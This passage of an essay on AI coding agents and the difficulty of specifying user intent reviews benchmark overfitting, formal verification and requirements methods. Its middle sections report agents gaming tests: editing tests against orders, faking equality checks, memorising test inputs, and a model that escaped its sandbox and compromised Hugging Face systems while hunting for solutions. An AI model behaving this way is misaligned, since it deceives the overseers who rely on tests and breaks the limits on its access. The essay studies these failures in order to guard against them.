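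Other failures in the same project did come from missing requirements. When the specification set a memory budget of 8 GB, the agent built a database that used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds. The team then added a line about leaving some memory free. Because each speed test lasted only 30 seconds, none of the finished databases reclaims the space used by old data.

The same code can be an exploit or a sensible design, depending on the user. One program ran 17% faster by using each key directly as a position in an array, which works only if the keys are closely packed whole numbers. Liu and colleagues treated this as cheating and scrambled the keys in later tests. They add that if a user's real keys are closely packed whole numbers, the specification should include that fact, and the shortcut is then legitimate.

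### A verified database that knew its benchmark

Proving that a program's answers are correct doesn't stop an optimizer from exploiting whatever else it is scored on. GenDB-V is a database system that AI agents wrote and formally verified. Its developers reported that it was 22 to 61 times faster than two established systems, Umbra and DuckDB. Database Architects' blog post *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) argues that ordinary query processing can't achieve this. On the blogger's machine, Umbra answers the benchmark's 22 queries in about 540 milliseconds, and just moving the data through memory takes about 280. Most of GenDB-V's gain came from structures that the agents designed for individual queries and the system builds while loading the data.

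GenDB-V also has a plainer mode without these structures, which is about three times faster than the other systems. There, the agents had used their knowledge of the program that generates the benchmark's data. It gives the i-th order the number

32 × ⌊i/8⌋ + (i mod 8)

where ⌊i/8⌋ is i/8 rounded down. The tenth order is therefore number 34. GenDB-V's code reverses the formula and goes straight to the tenth row, without having to search for order 34.

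*The engine knew the row numbers* (2026), a blog post by an AI agent that read the published code, explains how this passed verification. The code checks that the row holds the right order and searches for the order if it doesn't. The verifier Verus proved that the result is correct for every valid database. Users with differently numbered orders would get correct answers, but without this speedup. The post also reports that the lead developer accepted much of the criticism and plans to test a frozen version on workloads that the agents haven't seen.

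### Vibe verification

A model that writes its own specification can pass verification more easily by requiring less of the program. GitHub Next, which coined the term "vibe verification" for the result, says that such models tend to write conditions that rule out almost nothing, and that models tuned to produce proofs do the same.

It gives no figures, and the evidence elsewhere is mixed. The missing postconditions in *Verified but Vacuous* probably came from an example in the prompt. The silent corrections in *FaithformBench* fit the explanation better, because they were most common in systems trained specifically to translate into Lean. The explanation is still plausible, because if training rewards a model for each successful proof and doesn't penalise empty specifications, weak specifications will earn the reward more often than strong ones.

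### How often agents exploit tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often coding agents put passing the tests ahead of following the written task. They took two benchmarks, one of short programming problems and one of bugs in real software projects, and altered the tests to contradict the task description. In some tasks they changed one expected output, and in others they added a test that contradicted an existing one. An agent that follows the description can't pass, so every pass counts as cheating. The cheating rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 depended heavily on the conditions.

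| Tasks | Condition | GPT-5 cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Real projects | One expected output changed | 76% |
| Real projects | Contradictory tests | 54% |
| Real projects | Contradictory tests, looser instructions | 66% |
| Real projects | Contradictory tests, option to stop and ask for a person | 9% |
| Short problems | One expected output changed | 2.9% |
| Short problems | Contradictory tests, loose instructions | 92% |
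| Short problems | Contradictory tests, strict instructions | 1% |

The strict instructions told the agent to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. The loosest ones told it to follow the description and pass all the tests, which is impossible, so calling every pass cheating is a little harsh there. But the pass rate stayed above 85% when the instructions didn't mention passing the tests. Some agents edited the tests despite orders not to. Others wrote objects that compared equal to anything, or functions that counted their calls and returned a different answer on the second call.

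These models are now more than a year old, and *ImpossibleBench* covers only open conflicts between a task and its tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) evaluated newer agents using tests that were correct but incomplete. Its 30 tasks range from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents see tests of individual features, such as joining two database tables or grouping rows. Hidden tests combine the features as users will, according to the written specification. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. Large gaps were more common on larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

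Zhao and colleagues call this difference a reward hacking gap, but it also includes failures that aren't exploits. An agent can try to build a working database and still produce features that don't work together. Some cases were clearly exploits, including a "compiler" that consisted of 2,900 lines of memorised test inputs.

It isn't clear whether better models exploit tests less. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps, perhaps because they are better at building large programs that work. But Cursor, which sells a coding tool, compared standard benchmark runs with a stricter setup and found that newer models generally had larger gaps than older ones, though GPT models didn't show the same increase. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 91% of tasks in the standard runs and 82% in the strict ones. Cursor attributes its own model's gap partly to access to known fixes. A more capable model could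 well be better both at building software and at finding the answers.

Krentsel and colleagues describe a much more serious case from July 2026. An OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test broke out of its isolated environment and compromised production systems at the company Hugging Face while looking for the test's solutions. The task rewarded finding the solutions but didn't require the model to work them out inside the test environment.

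### When an incomplete goal must backfire

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, optimizing an incomplete goal eventually harms the user. In the paper's model, a list of quantities s describes the world, and the user prefers more of each. Each quantity has a minimum value, and resources are limited, so increasing one quantity eventually means reducing another. The user tells a machine about only some of the quantities, and the machine raises its score on those as far as it can.

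The first theorem is that if the machine settles in a final state, every omitted quantity is at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could improve its score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise a quantity that is scored.

The floor might be tolerable, so the second theorem needs two more conditions. Write U(s) for the user's utility, and C(s) ≤ 0 for the requirement that s be possible with the available resources. For every utility level u, the set of states with

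C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

must be bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. The floor of at least one omitted quantity must also be low enough. Then, however low a level u we choose, a low enough floor guarantees that optimization ends at u or below. This is true whichever quantities the user mentions, as long as at least one is missing.

For example, suppose a program divides 16 GB of memory between x GB of cache, which makes it faster, and y GB of backup copies. Doubling either adds one point to the user's utility, which is log₂ x + log₂ y. The two logarithms are the quantities in the theorem. The program starts with 4 GB of cache, and the user asks only for speed.

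| Cache, x | Backups, y | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 8 | 6.0 |
| 12 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 15 | 1 | 3.9 |
| almost 16 | 1/1024 | −6.0 |

The user gains at first, then loses. The user's utility never falls below 3.9 if something guarantees 1 GB for backups, but it can fall without limit otherwise. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the theorem among works that discuss limiting how hard a system optimizes, and in this example stopping at 8 GB would be best.

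The resource condition often holds for software, because memory, time and money are limited and a program can usually run faster by keeping fewer copies or skipping checks. The condition on the goal often doesn't hold. It requires that the machine can always improve its score by raising a quantity that counts, but an ordinary specification is either met or not. Once a program sorts correctly, giving up something else can't make it sort "more correctly". There is more to gain once someone adds an instruction such as "make it as fast as possible", as the Berkeley team did. A bad program can still meet a pass-or-fail specification, but the theorem doesn't imply that an optimizer must find it.

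How much the user can lose depends on what the program can access. A converter that can't use the network or write files can do little damage whatever its specification omits, but a program that runs a company's payments can do a lot. The theorem also assumes that optimization continues to the limit. Real agents stop after a certain number of attempts, possibly while optimization is still helping the user.

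### Saying what must not change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the harm disappears if the machine keeps every omitted quantity unchanged, because any gain in its score then benefits the user.

Specifications can include frame conditions, which state what a program must leave unchanged. The name comes from the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. To reason about an action in logic, one has to state what it changes and also the far larger number of things it doesn't. People take most of these for granted. Someone who asks a bank to add £10 to an account doesn't mention that the account's owner should stay the same.

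Verification languages have a compact way to say this. In Dafny, a deposit could have this contract:

```dafny
method Deposit(account: Account, amount: nat)
  modifies account
  ensures account.balance == old(account.balance) + amount
```

The last line requires the balance to rise by the right amount. The `modifies` line prevents the method from changing any other existing object, so nobody has to list the other accounts. But it allows changes to anything inside this account, including the owner's name. Writing ``modifies account`balance`` instead lets the method change only the balance.

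A frame condition protects only what the specification language can describe. A Dafny frame condition wouldn't stop a program from wasting electricity, because Dafny's model of memory doesn't include electricity. It is easier to prevent cryptocurrency mining by denying the program network access and limiting its processor time. Lorica similarly argues that taking away an agent's credentials is safer than telling it not to use them.

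Frame conditions can also forbid too much. In the memory example, keeping the backups at 12 GB prevents any loss but also the improvement from 5.6 to 6, because the cache has no room to grow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to hold a large and unknown set of things constant.

A new version of an existing program can be required to change only the program's speed. Krentsel and colleagues point out that the old program supplies many requirements that nobody wrote down. But its bugs become requirements too. Tests can also compare the two versions only on the inputs they try. If no test stores a 4 MB value, the new version could lose such values without anyone noticing. A proof that both versions always give the same results would cover the untested inputs too.

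### Hidden tests and separate authors

Agents can't tailor a program to tests they can't see or predict. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, though the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. The low rate mostly shows that the agents were unable to cheat, not that they would have stopped trying, because they were unlikely to match a wrong answer they hadn't seen.

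Hidden tests lose their value if the agent repeatedly gets feedback from them, because each failure reveals something about what they check. Krentsel and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some tests out of development entirely. The test data must also be unpredictable. After the sixfold speedup, Liu and colleagues recommended adding randomness to the values that the database couldn't reconstruct.

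If someone else writes the specification, the programmer can't lower the standard. At a minimum, an agent shouldn't be able to edit the tests its code must pass. Zhong and colleagues found that read-only tests prevented such edits, and that agents did better on the solvable tasks with read-only tests than with hidden ones. But agents could still write code that recognised particular tests.

The second author can also be an agent that looks for exploits. Liu and colleagues added an auditor that reads the program every few rounds and writes new tests when it finds an exploit. It accounted for about 1% of one run's $79 cost. The auditor caught the trick with the array positions, but ten audits missed a fault that corrupted three of 675 million reads. The correctness tests caught that fault. Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help, because reviewers who work from the same incomplete requirements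 can all overlook the same omission.

Experts who know what is physically plausible can catch some of the remaining exploits. The Berkeley reviewer read the code because a sixfold gain was surprising, and the Database Architects post began with a calculation of how fast a computer can move 15 GB through memory. Neither check required a better specification. But this works only when an exploit produces an implausibly good result, so a program that cheated to get a 5% improvement would probably not have attracted attention.

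## Usability, reasonableness and other intent that resists formal statement

In principle, adding a line to the requirements or the tests could have closed most of the gaps these optimizers exploited. It's much less clear what line to add to require that an app be easy to use or that code be readable. These are non-functional requirements, which concern how well a program works rather than what it computes. Some other wishes are missing from specifications because the user doesn't have them yet.

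### Stand-ins, judgements and discoveries

Some qualities have a measurable stand-in. People don't want a web shop to feel slow, and response time approximates that feeling, which nobody can measure directly. Amazon's 2007 paper on its database Dynamo gives the example of a service that guarantees a response within 300 milliseconds for 99.9% of requests, at a peak load of 500 requests per second. Engineers can measure whether the service meets this target, but a verifier can't prove it from the code alone, because response time also depends on the machines and the network.

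The percentage in a response-time target matters. Suppose a service answers 95% of requests in 100 milliseconds and the other 5% in ten seconds. It easily meets a target of 300 milliseconds for 95% of requests, but the rest are unbearably slow. Amazon chose a higher percentage partly because customers with long histories, who may be the most valuable, tend to have the slowest requests.

Other qualities need judgement in each case. Suppose a calendar app has to propose a "reasonable" time for a call between London and Sydney in December. Office hours in London, from 9 am to 5 pm, are 8 pm to 4 am in Sydney, so no time satisfies a rule that the call must fall within office hours in both cities. A human assistant might suggest 8 am in London, which is 7 pm in Sydney, but probably not on a Friday, and not if the person in Sydney puts a child to bed at seven. A programmer could add an exception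 for each of these, but the list has no obvious end.

Users discover other wishes only when they see the result. Someone asks for an email program that shows the newest messages first, gets it, finds the twelve replies in one conversation scattered among other mail, and realises that they wanted conversations kept together. The software engineer Barry Boehm wrote about such requirements in 2000, calling them IKIWISI, for "I'll know it when I see it". The email user's wish takes one line to specify, so the only difficulty is that the user discovers it late.

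### Gilb's measurable qualities

Tom Gilb, a software consultant, has argued for decades that no important quality has to stay vague. His rule is that anything one needs to quantify can be measured in some way that is better than not measuring it at all. In his notation, which he calls Planguage, every quality gets a scale, a way of measuring it and some target levels. For an app in which employees claim expenses, "easy to use" might become:

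```text
Ambition: Employees can claim expenses without help.
Scale:    Minutes a first-time user needs to submit a correct claim.
Meter:    Median of 20 employees, each claiming for the same 3 receipts.
Past:     14 (the paper form)
Fail:     8
Goal:     4
```

The developers now know that a median of nine minutes is unacceptable and that they can stop improving it once it reaches four. They can also measure the median, whereas they could argue indefinitely about whether the system is "easy to use".

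But the goal leaves out much of the original wish. Suppose 15 of the 20 employees finish in three minutes, and the other five, who are blind and rely on screen readers, give up. The median is still three minutes, so the app beats the four-minute goal. The test also covers only a first claim, and an assistant who files 40 claims a week may care more about keyboard shortcuts. If none of the test receipts is for a meal, developers struggling to reach four minutes could remove the page that explains which meals employees may claim.

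A good app can also miss the target. A warning about duplicate claims might add a minute to the median time but save people from waiting a month for their money.

Gilb proposes splitting a complex quality into simpler ones, each with its own scale. A scale for the share of people who never finish would expose the problem with screen readers. But every scale needs its own test, and someone still has to decide which parts of "easy to use" deserve a scale, which is again validation, though in a form that is easier to discuss.

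### Softgoals

In *Non-Functional Requirements in Software Engineering* (2000), Lawrence Chung, Brian Nixon, Eric Yu and John Mylopoulos call a quality such as usability a softgoal, meaning a goal without a clear-cut test of whether a design achieves it. A design can't be proved to meet a softgoal, only to "satisfice" it, a word the economist Herbert Simon used for finding a solution that is good enough.

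The method is to draw a graph that links each design choice to the softgoals it affects. The links have labels such as "helps" and "hurts", with stronger ones for a choice that is enough to settle the matter by itself. For the expenses app, part of the graph might look like this as a table:

| Design choice | Easy to use | Secure |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a password with every claim | hurts | helps |
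| Keep people logged in for a month | helps | hurts |
| Let people log in with a fingerprint | helps | helps |

The designer follows the links to see how well a set of choices serves each softgoal. Where one choice helps and another hurts, the designer decides which matters more and records the reason. If the company later has to support phones without fingerprint readers, the graph shows which decision to reopen.

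Softgoals show how qualities compete, which a list of separate targets handles badly. But a "helps" label doesn't specify the size of the effect, and if two designers disagree about a label, the graph gives them no way to tell who is right. A verifier can't use the graph either. Softgoals work well alongside Gilb's measurements, one of which can settle whether fingerprints made the app easier to use.

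### Why the law leaves "reasonable" vague

Lawyers have long argued about how precisely to state what people must do. They distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In a 1992 economic analysis, Louis Kaplow defined the difference by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before anyone acts, while a court does it for a standard afterwards, in the case before it.

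A rule therefore costs more to write, and a standard costs more to apply. In the simplest version, suppose writing a rule costs R, and judging a case under a standard costs b, compared with a for applying the rule. The rule is cheaper overall if the number of cases is more than

R / (b − a)

If a rule takes 40 hours to write and saves five minutes per case, it recovers the writing time after 480 cases. Software often makes the same decision millions of times, which favours rules. But if a language model can judge each case with the equivalent of only ten extra seconds of work, the rule needs 14,400 cases to recover that time, so standards become more attractive as judging a case takes less work.

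The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a deeper reason than cost for vagueness in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that forbids vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it's unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of general terms their "open texture", a phrase he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. He argued that it arises because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and because their aims are partly unsettled. They wanted a quiet park, but until somebody turns up with a toy car, they haven't decided how much quiet they would give up for a child's enjoyment.

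Hart's objection to complete specifications is stronger than Spolsky's. Spolsky assumed that the decisions exist and somebody has to write them down. If Hart is right, some of them don't exist yet, so U, the set of programs the user would be happy with, has no definite boundary for a specification to match. Writing a precise rule then means deciding cases before they arise, with less information.

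American courts tried to replace the standard of reasonable care with a fixed rule for railway crossings. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that a driver who can't otherwise tell whether a train is coming must stop and, if necessary, get out and look. Seven years later it heard the case of John Pokora. Parked railway wagons had blocked his view when a train hit his truck. Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that getting out is often futile and sometimes dangerous, because a train can arrive while the driver is walking back to the truck. The court went back to asking whether the driver had taken reasonable care.

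Standards can fail too. From the end of 1995, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars and required only a speed that was "reasonable and proper" in the conditions. A patrolman ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles per hour but didn't say what speed would have been acceptable. In 1998 the state's supreme court struck the law down as too vague because drivers couldn't know in advance what it prohibited. The legislature then set a limit of 75 miles per hour.

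Developers also usually have to decide in advance what "reasonable" means. No court reviews the times the calendar app proposes to the person in Sydney, so the developers can leave the word undefined only if a person or a model judges whether each proposed time is reasonable.

### Fifty-two programs for speeding tickets

Even a numerical speed limit leaves more to interpretation than it seems to. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues reported an experiment in 2013 in which 52 programmers, working separately, each wrote a program to enforce speed limits. Each program compared the limits with speeds recorded by a sensor in a real car during a commute of about an hour, then issued mock tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to a ticket for every reading above the limit.

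The programmers disagreed about whether a car that stays above the limit for ten minutes commits one offence or hundreds, whether a driver who briefly slows down and speeds up again commits a second one, and how far over the limit a reading must be to rule out sensor error. Police officers and courts settle such questions without much thought. Programmers whom the researchers told to follow the letter of the law issued far more tickets than those told to follow its intent.

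A third group received a detailed design specification that lawyers had reviewed. Its programs still differed, but by much less. This supports both sides, because the precise number in the law didn't determine the program, and a better specification removed much of the disagreement. But nobody could tell from the specification whether lawmakers would have made the same choices.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't wanted

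Software maintainers apply standards every day when they decide which changes to accept. AI-written code makes it possible to compare their decisions with test results on a large scale. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects and grades a model's fix by running tests.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four active maintainers of three of these projects review 296 AI-written changes, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR treated that figure as a measure of noise and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

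The difference is also large when measured by task length. METR estimated how long humans would take on tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant satisfying the maintainers. Both numbers are rough because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths.

Only part of this gap comes from intent that resists formal statement. The maintainers rejected some changes for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, but they rejected others for failing to fix the problem or breaking something else, which better tests could have caught. METR also notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. It adds that better prompting might solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the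 study is now more than a year old.

An earlier METR study, from 2025, found a starker gap on harder tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from large projects and passed the tests on about 38%, but METR's reviewers judged that none of its changes could be merged as they stood.

### Tests that demand too much

Tests can also reject code that people would accept. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had given up on the benchmark, partly for this reason. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its model o3 didn't consistently solve. According to Useful Machines, 59.4% of them had serious faults in the tests or the problem description. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) adds that 35.5% relied on function names that the task hadn't mentioned,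 and 18.8% checked for unrelated features. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

Such tests are unsound specifications, because they reject correct behaviour. The rate across the whole benchmark is probably below 59.4%, since OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing. That figure corresponds to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark if all the others are fine. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, and METR's maintainers found that the tests had wrongly rejected a fix for only one of the 27 problems they checked.

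OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others are so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The explanation, which applies to specifications generally, is that developers write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with its author, so the tests contain details of that change that another correct solution needn't share.

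### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, tried to measure directly whether maintainers would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark whose tasks come from the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. Ordinary tests check what the program does. Other checks reject changes that touch unrelated files and confirm that the agent's new tests fail on the old code. A language model grades qualities such as readability against a written rubric.

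One task was to send all of a program's warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. A warning with two lines should look like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the equivalent of this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions currently print the same text in the same place, so no postcondition on the program's output could distinguish them. But the maintainer objects to the second version because it will split every long warning in two if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file.

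Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks with stricter requirements. Cognition argues that models now follow long, careful specifications very well but still struggle with unstated constraints, such as reusing existing code or following a project's conventions. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, up from 32.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

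A change scores zero if it fails any essential requirement and otherwise earns points for each rubric item it meets, so a model that scores 49.1% could still be producing mergeable changes more than half the time. Some essential requirements are matters of ordinary correctness that the prompt doesn't state, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the prompt describes it in only one part of the code. Scores rose nearly 17 points from one version of Fable to the next, which suggests that models can learn much of what maintainers leave unstated.

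Recent models have fallen short of unwritten standards in other work too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Judging against a rubric

FrontierCode uses a model as a judge, which suggests a reply to the sceptics. If a model can grade a change against "the code should be easy to follow", nobody has to formalize readability. A team could prove what it can state precisely and leave the rest to the judge, much as GitHub Next's PDD Kit proves some requirements and tests the ones it has to assume without proof.

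How far to trust such a judge depends on how often it agrees with people. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 and human experts which of two chatbot answers was better. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. In 2025, Starace and colleagues at OpenAI tested judges with detailed rubrics for PaperBench, in which AI agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers. The best judge had an F1 score of 0.83 against expert grading, where 1 means it passed exactly the items the experts passed. Many of those items are factual, such as whether the code includes a certain experiment, so agreement about readability could well be lower.

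Lu and colleagues don't report how often FrontierCode's judge agrees with maintainers. They report that their grading wrongly passes 81% fewer solutions than SWE-Bench Pro's, but that figure covers the tests as well as the judge, and SWE-Bench Pro is not a demanding comparison. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, experienced engineers' judgments overlapped with the categories chosen by the audit's AI pipeline in 74% of cases, but the engineers were classifying faulty tasks, not assessing code.

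Disagreement between people limits these figures. If today's maintainers accept only 68% of the human changes that their projects once merged, no judge could agree with both the original and the current decisions on the other 32%. Some of the disagreement may reflect standards that have since changed, and a rubric would have to be updated as they do.

A good rubric also takes a lot of work. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task. As part of this, Lu and colleagues had them try to pass with a bad solution, as a lazy programmer might, and then write a valid solution that differed from the expected one to see if the rubric would reject it. These checks test the rubric for completeness and soundness, which a formal specification also needs to be tested for. The resulting rubric can be nearly as specific as a formal rule. A simple script could probably detect the problem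 with `LOG_WARNING()` now, although it took judgement to notice the problem in the first place.

An item such as "idiomatic" or "easy to follow" remains a standard, which the judge can assess but a script can't. But the judge may share the biases and blind spots of the model that wrote the code, and Zheng and colleagues found that models tend to rate longer answers higher even when they are no better. An agent that revises its code until the judge approves could exploit such a bias, just as the Berkeley agents exploited their benchmark. A judge's approval is therefore more like a colleague's opinion than a proof, though most projects already relied on colleagues' opinions to assess readability.

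A rubric is least useful for wishes users haven't discovered yet. For example, users won't think to ask an email program to "keep conversations together" until they have seen messages scattered. Cognition hopes that coding agents will learn to allow for such blind spots. A model could easily guess the wish for grouped messages, since so many email programs already group them. For a less common wish, it's probably quicker to have an agent build a rough version and let the user say what's wrong with it.

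## Intent formalization as a research programme

Users recognise some wishes only when they see the result, and trying out a rough version works for those. Many other wishes would fit in a line or two of checkable code, but nobody writes that code. In March 2026, Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, proposed having AI write it. *Intent Formalization* is named after this task, the automatic translation of informal user intent into checkable specifications, and sets out a decade of research on it.

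### Lahiri's proposal

The first code-writing models, in 2021, suggested a line or a small block at a time, and the programmer read each suggestion before accepting it. Agents now write, test and debug whole features, and some of their users never look at the code. Lahiri argues that this removes the traditional safeguard against misread requests. Verifiers could replace part of that safeguard, but they need a specification to check the code against. Someone must then check that the specification itself is right, which Lahiri considers the main bottleneck because only the user can judge that.

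Lahiri proposes that users specify only as much as the task warrants. A user who wants [1,3,4] from [1,2,3,2,4] can start by approving that one test, which takes seconds and rules out the other reading. A postcondition takes longer to check but covers every list, and a proof is worth having only where a mistake would be serious. The first tests should target likely misunderstandings, which Lahiri finds by looking for inputs on which different models' programs behave differently. This is a sensible use of the user's time, but it can miss misunderstandings that the models share. All six models that misread the Ansible request to copy a file misread it in the same way, so comparing their programs would not have revealed the mistake.

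Intent formalization starts from incomplete requests, such as "remove duplicates". A perfectly faithful translation of such a request into formal logic would omit whatever the user left out, so Lahiri wants tools that find what is missing and prompt the user for it. Autoformalization, by contrast, translates a complete text and aims to preserve everything in it.

Intent formalization also differs from writing better documents in English. Microsoft (2026) describes Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit, as a structured workflow for turning requirements into plans, tasks and validation steps for coding agents. Lahiri grants that such documents make code easier to trace back to a requirement, but no verifier can check a program against English. A language model can judge whether the two match, though it may misread the English in the same way the coding agent did.

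Lahiri lists seven open problems:

- Most results so far concern small, self-contained functions. It isn't clear what a postcondition should be for a program that keeps running and reacts to events.
- Most programming changes existing code. Someone who asks an agent to "add caching" also wants nearly everything else the program does to stay the same.
- Tools need a cheap way to decide what to ask the user. Comparing many candidate programs becomes expensive when each one is a large change.
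- Tools need better automatic measures of whether a specification is right, which could combine tests, mutations, user answers and comparisons with the code.
- Models and verifiers both struggle with specifications that use quantifiers and recursive definitions.
- Users need help to judge formal properties, such as explanations in plain language and a realistic indication of how confident the model is.
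- Specifications have to fit into the way teams work, from the first description of a problem to the checks that run on every change.

Choosing properties that cover a lot of code can save the user time. Lahiri describes ClassInvGen, a system that writes class invariants, which are conditions that every operation on a data structure must preserve. For instance, in a list whose items link to both neighbours, stepping forward and then back must return to the same item. According to Lahiri, one well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications of individual functions.

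### Postconditions that caught real bugs

The duplicates example comes from an early experiment in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 wrote one condition for each reading of the ambiguous description. The first required the output to contain as many different numbers as the input, and the second required every number in the output to occur exactly once in the input. The first accepts [1,2,3,4] and the second accepts [1,3,4], so a programmer can choose between them. Neither condition is complete, because a function that returns its input unchanged meets the first, and one that always returns an empty list meets the second.

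On small Python tasks, the researchers counted a postcondition as correct if a reference program satisfied it on every test, and measured its strength by the share of faulty programs it rejected. GPT-4 produced a correct postcondition for up to 96% of the tasks, and with the best prompts the correct ones rejected 81% of the faulty programs on average.

They then used Defects4J, a collection of historical bugs from large Java projects. A postcondition caught a bug if it held for the repaired code and failed for the faulty code. One bug was in a function that reverses a line's direction. It built the new line from two points, and rounding left only about ten correct digits. GPT-4 exposed the error with a postcondition that required the new direction to be exactly the negative of the old one.

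Across all the models and prompts in the experiment, the postconditions caught 64 of 525 bugs, or about one in eight. GPT-4 alone caught at most 47, or 9%. A developer looking for an unknown bug has no repaired version to show which postconditions are correct, and would have to investigate some false alarms. All the models are from 2023 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

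### TiCoder

TiCoder, which asks users about disputed cases, is the best evidence that a little formalization helps people. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes how it chooses its questions. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It scores each test by dividing the number of programs in the smaller group, passing or failing, by the number in the larger. If ten programs split five to five, the test scores 1; if they split nine to one, it scores 1/9.

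The user sees the highest-scoring test and marks it right, wrong or undefined (the input should never occur). TiCoder then discards the programs that conflict with the answer. For a function that should recognise "lowercase letters joined with an underscore", the user might have to decide whether `aa_bb_cc` counts. If every answer halved the candidates, five answers would narrow 32 programs to one.

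Fifteen professional developers judged AI-written code for benchmark tasks. They judged it correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it, and reported less mental effort with it. This is a large effect, but the study was small, and somebody else had set the tasks, so the developers didn't have to work out what they wanted.

A larger experiment replaced the user with a reference program that answered every question correctly. Within five answers, TiCoder's first suggestion was right about 46 percentage points more often, averaged over four models and two benchmarks. Real users make mistakes, and current models would start from a much higher base than the older ones tested. Fakhoury and colleagues also doubt that the method will scale to complicated tasks, where users may be unable to judge the tests.

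### Parsers from published standards

*3DGen*, by Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, addresses the far end of Lahiri's range, where a compiler generates the program from its specification. Its AI agents read the published description of a network format and write a specification in 3D, a language for data layouts. The system generates test messages from the draft, and the agents use the test results to revise it.

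3DGen produced verified parsers for 20 standard formats, including those for looking up internet addresses. This is useful because errors in such parsers are a leading source of security flaws. But 3DGen starts from a detailed public standard, so its task is closer to autoformalization than to working out what one user meant by a vague request.

### Cheaper proofs

The biggest advance since these experiments has been in proof. In November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the reference code for Signal, a widely used encrypted messaging protocol. One property is that an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code.

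Agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. Lean checked those lines, so users don't have to trust them, but they do have to trust about 26,000 lines that state the properties and describe how the processor behaves. The proof-writing agents worked autonomously, while people guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Crichton (2026), in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, divided the work similarly on a small data structure, writing the specifications largely by hand and using AI heavily for the proofs.

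Signal is a real system, so this is progress on the first of Lahiri's problems. But cryptographers had defined what they wanted from such a protocol long before any agent formalized it. Similarly, when Claude verified 123 open-source libraries, the specifications came from existing fuzz tests. These projects are weak evidence that a tool can draw out intent nobody has written down.

### PDD Kit

PDD Kit, which GitHub Next and Microsoft Research released in November 2026, tries to draw out users' intent. It runs inside Chopin, GitHub Next's environment for planning software with agents. Its agent reads the existing code and asks the questions a careful reviewer would ask. Two people must then approve the document that records the team's answers.

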